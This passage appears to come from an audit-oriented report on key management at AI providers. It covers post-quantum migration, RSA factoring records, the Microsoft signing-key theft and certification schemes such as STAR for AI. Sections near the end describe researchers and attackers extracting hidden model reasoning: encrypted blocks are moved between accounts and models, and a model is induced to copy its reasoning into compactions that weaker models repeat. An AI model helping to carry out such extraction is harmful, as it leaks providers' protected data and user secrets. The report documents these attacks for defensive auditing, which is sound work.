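Outside experts have tried to work out from the NSA's technical advisory which algorithms are affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, interpreted the advisory's list of algorithms to inventory as a warning about certain elliptic curves. Elliptic-curve cryptography and RSA are the two public-key methods that secure most web connections. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, objected that earlier NSA guidance made the same distinction, so the list could be the same whether or not there is a new attack. This is a good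 objection, so an auditor shouldn't accept a provider's assurance that its algorithm is unaffected.

Matthew Prince, chief executive of the network company Cloudflare, said the company had received a briefing. He advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). This is a sensible planning assumption because it doesn't require guessing the details.

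### Anthropic's lattice papers

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The two main post-quantum standards rely on certain lattice problems being hard to solve. ML-KEM lets two machines agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI said these papers are unrelated to the weaknesses they disclosed in December.

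The most prominent paper describes a quantum algorithm for attacking structured lattices, the kind with a repeating algebraic pattern that both standards use to keep their keys small. If *n* is the size of each repeating component and the number of components stays fixed, the running time grows as

*n*^O(log *n*)

With the new algorithm, the computation needed for an attack grows much more slowly with *n* than cryptographers had expected. If it grew exponentially, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would double the exponent. With the new algorithm, the exponent would grow by about 27%.

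The standards, however, keep *n* at 256 and gain security by adding components. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of outside cryptographers, estimates that attacking even the smallest versions this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The best earlier attacks need vastly fewer operations and are already impractical. NIST (2026) assessed the research and remains confident in its standards.

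There is still some reason for caution. CIRG expects the attack to improve, and mentions separate recent work that slightly weakens structured lattices against ordinary computers. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic is somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run. NIST has chosen a backup, HQC, based on different mathematics. The other three papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are slower but may be harder to attack.

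None of this is a reason to delay migration. CIRG points out that a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs.

### The 896-bit factoring record

RSA relies on large numbers being hard to factor into two primes. The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. In September 2026, PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that the record had been broken twice that month. Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September. Both used AI coding agents to adapt existing open-source software to run on graphics processors. According to the article, Weis said that many organisations with large fleets of these processors could now break 1024-bit keys.

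The best published method, the number field sieve, takes roughly

exp(1.92 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

steps to factor a number *N*. By this estimate, a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, while a 2048-bit number takes about 35 billion times as much. An auditor who finds a 1024-bit RSA key should therefore demand its immediate replacement. The record alone doesn't threaten 2048-bit keys, but the estimate assumes that nobody has a better method, and the December findings make that assumption less safe.

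### Which layers depend on public-key mathematics

The table shows what an attacker could do at each layer after breaking the public-key algorithm it uses.

| Layer | Usual method | Public-key mathematics? | Effect of a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored checkpoints and logs | AES-256 | No | None |
| Wrapped data keys | AES-256, sometimes RSA | Only with RSA | Opens copied data keys |
| Connections between machines, users and the KMS | TLS | Yes | Opens recorded traffic; lets an attacker impersonate a server |
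| Key release after attestation | Signed report and a temporary public key | Yes | Allows forged reports; opens recorded releases |
| Signatures on checkpoints, software and log digests | Digital signatures | Yes | Makes altered files look genuine |

No public evidence suggests that the December findings affect AES-256. The NSA told system owners to prioritise its list of approved algorithms, CNSA 2.0, which includes AES-256 (Stern, 2026). A large quantum computer would reduce a search through all 2^256 keys to about 2^128 steps, which is still too many to be practical.

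AI has also improved an attack on a weakened form of AES-128, which uses shorter keys than AES-256. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) describes how an Anthropic model improved the best attack on AES-128 cut down to 7 rounds of scrambling. Full AES-128 has 10 rounds, and AES-256 has 14. The attacker must choose 2^105 blocks of data and get them encrypted, which is as much data as about 650 billion billion one-terabyte checkpoints.

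For the post-quantum migration, a provider that encrypts its stored files with AES-256 needs to change how machines exchange keys and authenticate themselves, but it doesn't need to re-encrypt those files.

### Opening a recording years later

An attacker can copy encrypted material now and wait for a way to read it. The NSA says adversaries are already doing this. Envelope encryption doesn't fully protect a checkpoint against such an attacker, even though AES-256 encrypts both the file and its data key.

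1. In December 2026 an intruder copies an encrypted checkpoint and its wrapped data key from storage. Neither is readable.
2. The intruder also records the network traffic when machine 17 asks the KMS to unwrap that data key. TLS encrypts the reply with a temporary session key, which the two machines agreed on through public-key mathematics.
3. In 2030 the intruder obtains a method for breaking that key exchange and recovers the session key from the recording.
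4. The intruder decrypts the KMS's reply and finds the readable data key.
5. The data key opens the checkpoint copied in 2026.

The wrapping key never left the HSM, and the KMS log contains only machine 17's legitimate request. Rotating the wrapping key in 2027 would not have helped. But the intruder had to record the right connection, which normally runs inside the provider's own network or its cloud company's. Users' prompts are easier to record because they cross the public internet. In an ordinary chat service, TLS is their only encryption in transit, so breaking the encryption of a single session reveals the conversation.

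A copied data key that is wrapped with AES-256 would stay safe even if an attacker could factor RSA keys. But suppose a provider sends a partner packages that each contain an encrypted checkpoint and its data key, wrapped with the partner's RSA public key. Anyone who copied the packages and later factored the number in that public key could compute the private key and open them all. An attacker usually has to break TLS sessions one at a time, but has to break a long-lived RSA wrapping key only once. If the partner switches to a new key, this protects only packages sent afterward.

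### Mosca's inequality

The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for whether an organisation is already too late. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years the migration will take, and *z* the years until somebody can break the current algorithm. Some data is exposed if

*x* + *y* > *z*

Data sent *t* years from now must stay secret until year *t* + *x*. An attacker who records it under the old algorithm can read it before then if *t* + *x* > *z*. The provider sends its last vulnerable data at *t* = *y*, so some data is exposed if *x* + *y* > *z*.

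The next table assumes a break in five years, purely as an illustration.

| Material | Secrecy needed (*x*) | Three-year migration | Six-month migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password that the user will change | 1 year | Nothing exposed | Nothing exposed |
| Weights that rivals will overtake | 3 years | Recordings from the third year | Nothing exposed |
| Conversation about a diagnosis | 50 years | All recordings | All recordings |

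Migrating faster can determine whether weights are exposed. A provider needs a defensible value for *x*, and it could reasonably use its estimate of when the EU Code will exempt its model because a more capable one can be downloaded.

A faster migration reduces how many more personal conversations an attacker can record, but it doesn't protect those already recorded. Deleting the provider's log doesn't protect them either, because the attacker has a separate copy. This is a good reason to upgrade users' connections first, although a company that ranks its assets by commercial value would probably start with the weights.

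Nobody knows *z*, the time until an attacker can break the algorithm. Mosca's test was meant for quantum computers, but *z* now also has to cover attacks run on ordinary computers. It could shrink suddenly if someone steals the laboratories' unpublished findings. US intelligence officials fear China might do this, according to the Axios report that Constantin describes. If a well-funded attacker can already break an algorithm, *z* is zero and everything listed in the table is exposed.

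Signatures need a different test. A forged signature is useful only while some machine still accepts the old algorithm, so signatures are at risk when *y* > *z*, however long the data must stay secret. This is partly why official timetables have put signatures later. The executive order of June 2026 gives the most important US federal systems until the end of 2030 to replace key exchange and until the end of 2031 to replace signatures, according to Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026). Valsorda argues that signatures are now urgent too. He is right to worry, because an attacker who could forge a serving machine's certificate might get data keys directly from the KMS.

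### Approved algorithms and where the provider uses them

CEK-04 requires algorithms that meet industry standards and suit the data's sensitivity. It doesn't name specific algorithms, so a provider that uses 2048-bit RSA everywhere can probably still pass. NIST's final transition report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), lists the older algorithms and their replacements. According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), the report deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at all approved sizes after 2030. NIST now plans a faster timetable, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026). An auditor can pass the provider on CEK-04 today and still record its dependence on the older algorithms as a risk.

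The approved list should include only finished standards. In July, the Anthropic model that improved the AES attack also recovered working signing keys for two test keys of HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was still considering. The recovery took a few hours on one server.

For key exchange, CIRG encourages hybrids, which combine algorithms based on different mathematics. The two machines run both exchanges, obtain secrets *k*₁ and *k*₂, and derive the session key from the pair:

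*K* = Hash(*k*₁, *k*₂)

A common hybrid key exchange combines an elliptic-curve algorithm with ML-KEM, so an attacker has to break both to read the traffic. The NSA previously recommended against hybrids, but Valsorda notes that the agency's December advisory permits them.

A machine that accepts a signature from either an old algorithm or a new one is only as secure as the weaker algorithm, because an attacker can choose which signature to forge. It gets the protection of a hybrid scheme only if it requires both signatures, so that an attacker has to forge both.

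The provider also needs a list of where it uses each algorithm, because the key inventory leaves out the temporary keys that machines create for each connection. The table gives invented entries for Model A.

| Place | Algorithm now | Planned replacement | Auditor's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored checkpoints | AES-256 | None needed | Inspect a sample of files |
| Serving machines to the KMS | Elliptic-curve key exchange | Hybrid with ML-KEM | After the switch, offer only the old method; the KMS should refuse |
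| Checkpoint signatures | RSA, 3072-bit | ML-DSA | After the switch, present a file with only an old signature |
| Server firmware | Elliptic-curve signature fixed in hardware | New servers | Compare purchase records with the replacement plan |

Firmware signatures may be the hardest to fix. The NSA warns that changing their algorithms after purchase can be difficult or impossible, so a server bought today without post-quantum signatures could remain vulnerable for its whole life. The auditor should check what the provider's latest hardware orders require.

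### Changing an algorithm without an outage

Soghoian warns that a rushed migration to quantum-resistant encryption can take down important systems and cost far more than a planned one. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, also recommended a "measured approach" for most users and systems, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). But Horne wants organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to move faster, and a leading model provider has both.

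CEK-05 requires the provider to review and approve changes to its encryption technology, and CEK-06 requires it to weigh their downstream effects, which can be large. For example, an ML-KEM-768 public key is 1,184 bytes, compared with 32 for the popular elliptic curve X25519, and some older network equipment mishandles the longer messages needed to open a connection. Customers' software and the provider's HSMs may not support the new algorithms.

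A useful change record for the KMS connections would list the affected systems, the person who approved the switch, the test results and the conditions for rolling it back. The auditor should read the rollback plan carefully. If the new setting prevents serving machines from loading a model, an engineer may be right to turn the old key exchange back on, but an attacker could then record traffic again to decrypt later. The old setting therefore needs an expiry date, just as emergency access to a key does. Without one, the provider could report a completed migration while some of its machines still use the old algorithm.

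NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines crypto agility as the ability to replace algorithms while preserving security and ongoing operations. An auditor can test this by asking the provider to switch one unimportant service from one approved algorithm to another, and then back. If that takes six weeks because the provider has to edit 40 programs that name the algorithm in their code, the provider isn't ready to replace a broken algorithm in an emergency.

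### The risk register

CEK-07 requires a risk programme for encryption and keys. The programme's central record is the risk register, where the provider lists each risk, its owner and the decision about it. For each use of public-key cryptography, the provider should record its values of *x* and *y* and the range of *z* it considered. For inference traffic, the provider might assume a secrecy period of 50 years and a break at any time from now to 2035, and conclude that user connections must move by March 2027.

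The auditor can't prove the provider's estimate of *z* wrong, but can check whether the provider changed it when the evidence changed. NIST called re-evaluating such projections urgent. If the register in January 2027 still lists RSA as safe until the first large quantum computer appears, that would suggest nobody has reviewed it since the December announcements.

### Certificates under FIPS 140

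A FIPS 140 certificate shows that a laboratory tested a particular version of a cryptographic module, such as a software library or an HSM, and that NIST and its Canadian partner accepted the results. FIPS 140-3 is replacing FIPS 140-2. Under NIST's schedule, the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates stayed active until 21 September 2026 and then moved to a historical list. US federal agencies may keep using modules on that list in existing systems after assessing the risk, but shouldn't choose them for new systems.

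The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines give both FIPS 140-2 and FIPS 140-3 as examples, so a provider may satisfy the wording by showing the auditor a FIPS 140-2 certificate, even if it is no longer active. An older HSM doesn't become insecure when its certificate stops being active, so the auditor shouldn't fail it for this reason alone. For an existing module, the auditor can reasonably ask for a dated risk decision and a replacement plan. Any module bought since September should have an active FIPS 140-3 certificate.

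The auditor should look up the certificate number in NIST's public database and compare the listed version and settings with those on the machine. A supplier may advertise a product as "FIPS validated" when the certificate covers an older version or only a special mode that the provider has switched off.

Adding ML-KEM for the post-quantum migration changes the cryptographic module, and the new version may have to wait for its own certificate. A NIST official told CyberScoop that the agency would be much further through its queue if it had not recently lost staff. For a while, a provider may have to choose between a certified library that lacks ML-KEM and an uncertified one that includes it. For user connections, I think the newer library is usually the better choice, provided it comes from a well-tested source and the provider records the exception that CEK-03 requires. The certificate covers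 how well the module implements its algorithms, so a certified RSA module would still have any weakness found in the mathematics of RSA.

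## What past breaches and leaks show about keys

The attackers in the following cases stole a key, got a system to decrypt material for them, or found unprotected data. As far as anyone knows, none of them broke an encryption algorithm.

In 2023 hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior American officials. This is the best-documented theft of a key, though it happened outside AI. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is unusually detailed because Microsoft cooperated and the board, a panel of US government and industry experts, interviewed 20 organisations.

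### The theft of Microsoft's signing key

Microsoft's login system used the stolen key to sign tokens, not to encrypt data. Tokens are short digital passes that prove to an email server that a user has logged in. Anyone with the key could make a valid token in another user's name without knowing that user's password.

The thieves were Storm-0558, a hacking group that investigators link to the Chinese government. In May and June 2023 the group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

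Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. Its login system for businesses replaced signing keys automatically, but staff replaced the consumer system's keys by hand, and not often. In 2021 Microsoft linked a major cloud outage to this manual process and stopped replacing consumer keys. It had no automatic alert for old keys, so the pause continued for two years.

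The key should have worked only for consumer accounts. But customers had asked for a single place to look up Microsoft's active signing keys, so Microsoft listed the consumer and business keys together. It didn't adequately update the software that checks tokens to tell the two kinds of key apart, and Exchange Online, its hosted business email service, accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. Storm-0558 could therefore open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox.

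Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest insider and a secret quantum computer. In September 2023 it announced that the most probable source was a crash dump, but it never found a dump containing the key. It told the board in November that the announcement was inaccurate, but corrected it publicly only in March 2024. Microsoft also suspects a connection with an earlier break-in, when Storm-0558 was inside its corporate network between April and August 2021 through the account of an engineer from a company it had bought. The board found no direct evidence for that connection. It also remains unclear whether the group took other keys.

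The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security team had written an alert rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual mailbox access. The rule had caused false alarms before, but the team investigated when it triggered on 16 June and called Microsoft the same day. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and took ten days to realise that its own login system had never issued the tokens. By 27 June it had invalidated the key and cleared cached credentials derived from it.

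The rule relied on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium licence, which few of the other victims had. Microsoft turned on the log for the Commerce Department after the intrusion, but couldn't supply earlier entries.

### Which controls would have mattered

The table matches each failure with a control from the AI Controls Matrix and a test that might have exposed it.

| Failure | Control | Possible test |
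|---|---|---|
| The key stayed active more than two years after its planned retirement | Deactivation (CEK-17) | List all active keys by age |
| Staff stopped replacing keys after an outage | Rotation (CEK-12) | Look for gaps in the rotation log and ask who approved them |
| Nothing warned staff about old keys | Inventory (CEK-21) | Let a test key pass its expiry date and wait for the alert |
| Business email accepted a consumer key | Single purpose (CEK-11) | Present a token signed with the wrong key |
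| Nobody could trace the theft | Records of key use (LOG-12) | Ask for logs from every system that has held a copy of the key |
| A customer noticed first | Alerts (LOG-12) | Present a signed test token that the login system never issued |

Retiring the key on time would have prevented this intrusion, because every email server would have rejected its signature by 2023. But if Storm-0558 still had a working method for stealing keys, it could have stolen the next one too. If the group took the key during the 2021 break-in, as Microsoft suspects, destroying it on schedule that March would have meant it no longer existed when the group tried to steal it in April.

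Attempts to use a retired key can also help catch whoever stole it. After Microsoft invalidated the 2016 key, it knew that any new signature made with that key was malicious, and it used later attempts to work out what the group had been doing. A model provider can do the same by setting an alert for any use of a retired key.

The failures were much worse in combination. An auditor who examined the consumer login system in 2022 might have rated the overdue key a moderate problem, because it was meant to protect only personal email. The mistake that made the key dangerous was in the business email software, which a different auditor might have been reviewing. To find such combinations, auditors have to test what a key can open instead of relying on its description in the inventory.

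Something similar could happen at a model provider. A KMS decides whether to unwrap a data key partly by checking the requester's identity, which many login systems prove with signed tokens. A thief who could forge a token for the serving system could obtain the data keys of production checkpoints without stealing the wrapping key. The Cloud Security Alliance wants providers to inventory general infrastructure keys separately from model keys. The keys that sign login tokens would normally be in the infrastructure inventory, so an auditor who examined only the model keys would miss them.

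The signing system's log wouldn't help much either, because a thief with a copy of the key can sign tokens on another computer. A better check is to compare the tokens that services accepted with the login system's records of the tokens it issued. If an accepted token isn't in those records, either it was forged or the records are incomplete.

### The open database at DeepSeek

In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to anyone on the internet, with no password. It contained more than a million log entries, including readable chats and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it.

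Ordinary encryption at rest would have made no difference, because anyone could query this database. DeepSeek could have protected the chats by encrypting each one before it entered the database, under a log key that the database couldn't use. Visitors would then have seen only encrypted text.

Logging the secret keys was a separate mistake, and closing the database didn't make them safe again. A provider in this position has to assume that somebody copied every exposed key, revoke them all under CEK-13, and search its logs for any use of them since the database was first exposed. An auditor would ask when the provider revoked each key and compare that with the time of the report.

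### Encrypted reasoning that anyone could send back

In 2026 researchers found a problem with how Anthropic, Google and OpenAI decrypted their models' reasoning, the long working notes that a model writes before it answers. The three providers hide these notes from customers, partly so that competitors can't train on them. But their APIs send the customer an encrypted copy so that the provider doesn't have to store the notes. The customer's program returns the copy with the next question, and the provider decrypts it for the model.

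In Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, the cryptographer Matthew Green describes copying these encrypted blocks from one account to another. OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems accepted them, so he concluded that each company was probably using "a single global key". *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) draws the same conclusion from separate experiments, which also covered Google.

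That conclusion is plausible but not certain. A provider could instead have thousands of keys and a service that picks the right one for any block, regardless of who sent it. An outsider couldn't tell the two designs apart, and no provider had described its cryptography in detail by July 2026. In either case, the systems decrypted one customer's material in response to another customer's request.

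Green couldn't get the models to reveal much, but Panfilov and colleagues did by sending a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a cheaper model from the same company, which had weaker safeguards and repeated it. On 120 programming problems per model, the recovered text was typically as long as the original, judging by the tokens the providers billed. The matching length makes wholesale invention unlikely, though it doesn't prove that every word was right.

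Developers often publish records of their sessions with AI agents, including the encrypted blocks. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 blocks from 6,708 public sessions and found personal data or credentials in 4.9% of the sessions. Real users' sessions contained 62 API keys (passwords that programs use) and 33 ordinary passwords. Some of the decoded data did not appear in the visible conversation, so a developer who had removed every secret from the text could still have published one.

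A provider can prevent this by binding each block to its origin. If *r* is the reasoning and *k* the key, the provider computes

*c* = Encrypt(*k*, *r*, *a*),  where *a* = (account, conversation, model)

As with the AWS encryption context, decryption fails unless the provider supplies the label *a* used for encryption. The provider must take the label from the current request, because a thief could copy a label stored with the block.

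Separate keys for each account would also limit the damage if somebody stole one. But a customer could still move reasoning between models within the same account, which is all a competitor needs. To prevent that, the label has to include the model.

Replacing keys regularly would have helped protect the published sessions. If a provider destroyed each reasoning key after 30 days, for example, not even the provider could decode a block from an older session. Customers would lose the hidden reasoning from conversations they resumed after a month, which seems acceptable. Green noted that the apparent global key changed infrequently and was used even for customers who had asked the provider to retain no data.

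Anthropic told Green that it saw no security implications in his findings, and OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce them. He published them in May 2026. In July somebody used a similar weakness on a large scale. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI counted 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, the day it stopped the campaign. OpenAI attributed a core part of the campaign to people working for the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but published no evidence.

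OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that the operators "did not break our encryption". That is true, but they didn't need to break it. An auditor can test for this weakness in a few minutes by sending a block from one test account through another and checking that the provider refuses it. Under CEK-07, the provider should also have entered Green's report in its risk register in May, with a named owner and a review date.

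All three providers have since fixed the original problem. Panfilov and colleagues say the fixes mostly tie each block to the conversation and model that produced it.

### The compaction flaw

After OpenAI's first fix, researchers at the security company Xint found in August 2026 that they could still extract hidden reasoning through compactions, the shorter encrypted items that OpenAI's system can create when a conversation becomes too long. *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* (Becker, 2026) explains that OpenAI had blocked the transfer of reasoning to a different model, but the block didn't apply to compaction because it used the same model that had produced the reasoning. The researchers got that model to copy its reasoning into the compaction, then gave the compaction to two older models, which repeated the contents.

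Compactions were still portable between models, so the fault was again in the limits on decryption. The older models shouldn't have received the readable text, whether OpenAI used one key for all its models or used several keys without checking which model made the request. OpenAI deployed a fix on 23 October and paid the researchers $6,000.

The important step for an auditor is when the system decrypted protected material and encrypted it again as a new item with looser limits than the original. The same thing can easily happen with weights. Suppose an engineer makes a compressed version of a production checkpoint for an experiment, and the training cluster saves it under the research key, which 200 people can use. Every control on the production key still works, but the whole research department can now get most of the model. The inventory should record which checkpoint each new one came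 from, and the provider should give the copy the original's restrictions unless somebody approves a change.

OpenAI has continued to tighten its limits, and its system now discards hidden reasoning if anyone edits an earlier message in the conversation, according to O'Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. In OpenAI's internal test, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an agent is going wrong. His objection is reasonable, because the encryption that blocks competitors also prevents a customer's own auditor from reading its agents' reasoning.

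### Weights that Meta had already handed over

Key controls can't prevent a leak by someone who is supposed to have the readable file. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, and gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted them on the forum 4chan, and anyone could download them.

Encrypting the files for delivery would have protected them only in transit. The approved researchers needed decrypted weights to do their work, and they could copy those as easily as any other file.

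A leak becomes much more likely as the number of recipients grows. In a hypothetical case where each recipient is 99.9% reliable, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 1% with ten recipients and 63% with 1,000. Vetting each applicant carefully therefore isn't enough when there are many of them.

A provider can support outside research without this risk by keeping the weights and letting researchers send requests to the model. When research needs direct access to the weights, the provider can share them with only a few recipients or supply protected machines, with the weaknesses described earlier. It could also give each recipient a slightly different copy, so that it can trace a leaked file to its source. This doesn't recover the file, but it may discourage people from leaking it.

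### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The technique is common and legitimate when the developer has permission. The stolen reasoning in the previous cases was valuable mainly because it makes distillation work better. Panfilov and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small model trained on another model's answers scored 68.4% on a mathematics test. Adding reasoning that the researchers had reconstructed from the answers and summaries raised the score to 76.0%.

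On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and called distillation the "critical core" of their development strategy. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* describes how the companies allegedly spread their requests over many accounts, cloud services and unofficial resellers, and switched routes when a provider blocked one.

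Anthropic had already described similar campaigns against its Claude models in *detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which attributes more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. The company says it traced the campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and signs in the infrastructure, and that industry partners confirmed some of them. Shared payment methods and coordinated timing suggested that DeepSeek was spreading its traffic over many accounts, partly to avoid detection.

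None of those exchanges would appear in a KMS log, because the serving system needs the data key only to load the model, however many questions a customer then asks. They would not appear in storage logs either, and the outgoing traffic would consist of ordinary answers to paying customers.

The defences are therefore outside key management. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* lists model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. An auditor of keys should state that distillation is outside the audit's scope, because a customer who reads that a provider's "model is protected against theft" could reasonably think otherwise. Of the defences against distillation, only the encryption of hidden reasoning belongs in the audit, because a weak limit on decryption can make distillation cheaper. Panfilov and colleagues estimate that decoding 10,000 pieces of reasoning cost about $720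 before the fixes.

### Thefts that never become cases

Case reports are good evidence of how controls fail, especially in combination, but poor evidence of how often, because the share of thefts that are both detected and disclosed can't be worked out from the reports themselves. Three public cases would suggest about six thefts if that share is half, and about 60 if it is one in 20.

The Microsoft theft could easily have stayed hidden for much longer. Of the 22 organisations, the State Department noticed first, using a log that few of the others had bought. Microsoft also told the Cyber Safety Review Board that Storm-0558 had used more sophisticated covert networks in the past. It believed that an earlier disruption had forced the group to use equipment that was easier to identify. The best public account of a stolen key therefore exists partly because the thieves were less well hidden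 than usual and one victim had paid for better logs. Publicly known cases will tend to involve careless attackers or observant victims, so a provider that prepared only for those would be less ready for attacks that are harder to detect.

None of the AI cases above involved a thief using a provider's wrapping key to decrypt its weights. This may be because providers protect those keys well, because thieves have found easier routes, or because nobody has noticed or admitted such a theft. A provider has commercial reasons to keep a theft quiet, and an intelligence service that has stolen a model also has strong reasons to keep it secret.

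An auditor can get better figures from the provider's internal incident register, which should include mistakes that caused no known harm, such as overdue keys, forgotten permissions and secrets in logs. If the register lists five of 53 model keys as overdue in one year, the auditor can compare that rate with the following year's. A large provider with an empty register probably isn't recording its mistakes.

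## Certificates, self-assessments and outside security reviews

Unlike an auditor working inside the company, customers, journalists and most researchers can't ask for the incident register, so they have to judge a provider's key management from what it publishes or agrees to share. This is usually an entry in a public registry, a few certificates, an audit report shared under a confidentiality agreement and the company's own statements about security.

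### STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance runs the STAR registry, where companies post security assessments so they don't have to answer a separate questionnaire from every customer. It holds more than 3,400 assessments, according to Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does*. Its branch for AI services, STAR for AI, opened in October 2025 and takes its criteria from the AI Controls Matrix (AICM).

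At Level 1, the provider completes and publishes the AI-CAIQ, a questionnaire about the AICM's controls. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* states that this involves no third-party audit. The provider can also submit its answers to Valid-AI-ted, a service that uses AI to score them. A passing score earns a badge, which means that the self-assessment met benchmarks for "completeness, clarity, and governance maturity" (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). If a company wrote a complete and clear description of key rotation but never rotated its keys, the software could not detect it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Valid-AI-ted* describes the goal of a future registry that continuously reads configuration data and audit logs, which would provide far better evidence.

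In the version for cloud companies, only the company that submits the answers sees the score for each question. Members of the Cloud Security Alliance can resubmit as often as they like and others up to ten times, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance brings AI-assisted auditing to cloud computing*. This helps companies improve, but a customer looking at the badge can't tell whether the company changed its key management between attempts or only reworded its answers.

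Level 2 adds an outside auditor. When it launched in November 2025, it required a scored AI-CAIQ and a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025). ISO/IEC 42001 covers areas such as impact assessments, data quality and responsibility for AI systems, but has no specific control on encryption keys. A company could therefore get an early Level 2 listing without anyone testing its keys, because the auditor could certify it without looking at its KMS, and the software that scored its answers about keys had no access to the KMS.

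The rules have since become stricter. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (2026) requires certification firms to assess the AICM as part of the ISO audit. Companies can also now reach Level 2 through ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2, according to the alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*. The *Submission Guide* (2026) requires the auditor to submit the certification for the ISO routes.

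| Route | Who assesses the key controls | Does anyone have to test a key? |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | The provider | No |
| Level 1 with badge | The provider, then scoring software | No |
| Level 2 as launched in 2025 | The provider, then scoring software | No |
| Level 2 by ISO certificate, 2026 rules | A certification firm | It has to assess the controls, but may do so mainly from documents |
| Level 2 by SOC 2 | An accounting firm | Depends on the controls and tests in the report |

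Certification firms score the controls with a maturity model, which measures how effectively a company implements and manages them, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (2026). A company can get a high maturity score without setting strict limits. For example, the provider described earlier that lets forty people change key permissions might score well because it has an excellent process for approving them.

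A provider may also answer "yes" to a question about a control that has minor gaps, as long as it documents them with a plan and a target date. For example, a provider that rotates its production keys automatically but its research keys by hand could answer "yes" on rotation and promise to automate the rest by June. This is reasonable if the customer reads the explanation, but the provider decides which gaps are minor, and a customer who only counts "yes" answers will miss those gaps.

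### What Anthropic and OpenAI have filed

The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) contains only an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate dated 21 October 2025. Anthropic has not posted a questionnaire there, so the listing has no answers about keys. In March 2026 the alliance showed the certificate under the heading "STAR Level 2", with the words "Third-Party Audit". By December it had moved the certificate to "Partner Entries". A customer who looked in March could easily have concluded that an auditor had assessed Anthropic against the AICM.

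OpenAI has filed a Level 1 self-assessment that covers its API and the business and education versions of ChatGPT. It used the older questionnaire for cloud services, not the AI-CAIQ. In August 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024) marked the assessment "Deprecated" because OpenAI had not updated it since June 2025. The label doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI fails to comply.

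StackPosture, a site that tracks companies' certificates, reports that OpenAI offers the questionnaire on its trust portal. Each question can be answered yes, no or not applicable, with space for an explanation. The questions concern encryption and keys in a cloud service, so a "yes" on key rotation may not apply to the keys for research checkpoints. The answers are nearly 18 months old, and many permissions can change in that time.

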